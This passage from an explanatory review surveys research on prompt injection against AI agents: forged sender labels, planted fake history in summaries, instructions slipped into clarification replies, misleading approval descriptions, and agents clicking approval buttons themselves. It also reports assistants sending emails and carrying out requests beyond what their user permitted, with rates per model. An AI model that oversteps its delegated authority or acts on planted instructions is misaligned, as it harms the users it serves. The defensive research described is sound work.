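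If the company starts paying on such emails, however, more people may forge them. With this check, paying stops being worthwhile once more than about 3.8% of claims are forged. At 10%, paying every claim that passes would cost $50 per claim, compared with $18 for refusing them all.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem covers only cases in which a genuine claim and a forged one leave the agent with the same evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't prove such cases exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. If a trusted source tells the agent whether an action is appropriate, the agent no longer has the same evidence in both situations, so the theorem doesn't apply.

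Letter (b) isn't such a case if the assistant can open a reliable delivery record. That record shows March 3, but it would show April 2 if the letter were honest. An assistant that pays without checking the record makes an avoidable mistake. The unauthorised replies in the first experiment were also avoidable, since the user had asked only for a summary.

A corollary extends the result to every method an agent might use to verify claims, but it assumes that each method leaves at least one pair of cases that look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally for this assumption. Attackers can invent unlimited circumstances, and any verification method covers only some of them, so some ambiguity will probably remain for an agent with broad duties. That ambiguity need not affect the most harmful actions. For example, a shop could require a verified delivery date for every payment and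 let the assistant use its judgement about apologies and discount codes.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit, on software that rewrites prompts before a model sees them. Such software can't make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The result doesn't cover defences that can reject a prompt outright. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem does apply to refusals, but only where the evidence is identical.

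### Verifying the claim

An attacker can forge a label describing where text came from. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested labels that identify the sender of a message in ordinary language. Claude failed to refuse 13% of attacks with a strong label and 52% when the attacker forged the label, even though the system prompt had warned that incoming text was untrusted. To rule out forgery, the software has to confirm the sender by other means, such as a signature.

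Models can check some kinds of forged text more easily than others. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studied coding agents that summarise their earlier work when the history gets too long. An attacker can plant text that looks like an earlier exchange, and the agent may include it in the summary as real history. If the text imitates the agent's own checks or a tool's output, the agent can compare it with the record of what it did, but it has no such way to check whether the user approved something.

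In runs where that record contained a genuine security audit, the summaries still attributed the forged approval to the user nearly every time. But the agents carried out the action in only 1 of 50 runs, because the concerns in the audit outweighed the approval. This is encouraging for letter (c), where the refund assistant could compare the finished check with its own record. It is less helpful for the phone call, which the assistant took no part in.

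Another approach checks whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) applies this test to agents that choose between competing offers, such as software packages. It argues that no other test can separate an attack from ordinary marketing in that setting. Simply labeling the claim had no effect, because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim anyway. The software running the agent therefore has to act on the test's result, rather than leave that to the agent.

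The phone call is a borderline case under this test, since a customer can't grant an exception but can report that an employee did. The shop could settle the matter by honouring only exceptions that employees have entered in its system, but an honest customer would then lose the refund whenever an employee forgot to enter one.

Software can also compare an action with the user's request. In a design by Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, a policy engine checks each tool call against the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules before the call runs. Google Cloud now uses the design in its platform for business agents, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. A check like this should catch an assistant that sends an email when the user asked only for a summary. It would have more trouble with letter (b), because the shop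 wants the assistant to pay refunds.

### Asking the user

An assistant that can't verify a claim could ask someone who might know. This works for a message forged in the user's name, because the user knows whether she wrote it. But a shop manager with no record of the phone call can't verify it either, unless the manager can find the employee who took it.

Asking also gives attackers another way to plant instructions. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, removed one necessary detail from each user request, such as the recipient of an email, so that the agent had to ask for it. They planted a malicious instruction in the reply. The table compares this with the same attack through a tool's output when the request was complete.

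| Model | Ordinary task | After asking for a detail |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Attacks succeeded more often mainly because of the channel the reply came through, and this effect was consistent. Being in the middle of a clarification had mixed effects by itself. A filter adapted to these attacks lowered their success rate on Gemini-3-Flash only to 27.0%. The test assumes that an attacker can insert text into the reply, so it mainly shows why an application should ask for clarification through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

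The person also needs to see what the agent is about to do. If the agent writes the description, planted text can lead it to describe a harmful action as harmless. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an approval card that separate software fills in from the actual tool call. When the approver compared the card with the task, false descriptions succeeded 3% of the time, down from 54%. But flooding a simulated human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

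Online services usually treat a click on "approve" as the user's consent. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows that this assumption fails when an agent controls the browser, because the agent can click "approve" itself. When the agent was given a defensive instruction, 1 in 10 attacks succeeded on pages that labelled the parties involved, compared with 7 in 10 on pages without those labels. A check run by the service, using a list of what the current task allows, gave the same result on both kinds of page.

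### Learning from earlier requests

Users rarely spell out everything an assistant may do, but earlier requests can make the limits clearer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios with no attacker. A user lets the assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something beyond what the user allowed. In half of the runs, the assistant had first handled between one and ten permitted requests. The table shows how often it carried out the request that wasn't permitted.

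| Model | No earlier requests | With earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests in both conditions, so the history hadn't just made them reluctant to act. But some of the labels are debatable. In one published scenario, the user allows the assistant to "make or update tasks" for a colleague, who later asks it to mark a task as high priority. The study counts this as overstepping, although many people would call it an update.

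An attacker who behaves well at first may also lead the assistant to trust later requests. *ContextLure* (2026) found that an attacker can select details from harmless past interactions and use them to strengthen a later attack. Because these details may all be true and correctly sourced, the paper recommends checking each action against a separate record of permissions.

A clearer instruction from the user helped more than history did. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to handle with a request to send something to an outside contact, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed personal sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. These requests included no forged approval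 or persuasive argument, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added instruction would work against either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that an overly broad restriction can make an assistant refuse work the user wants done.
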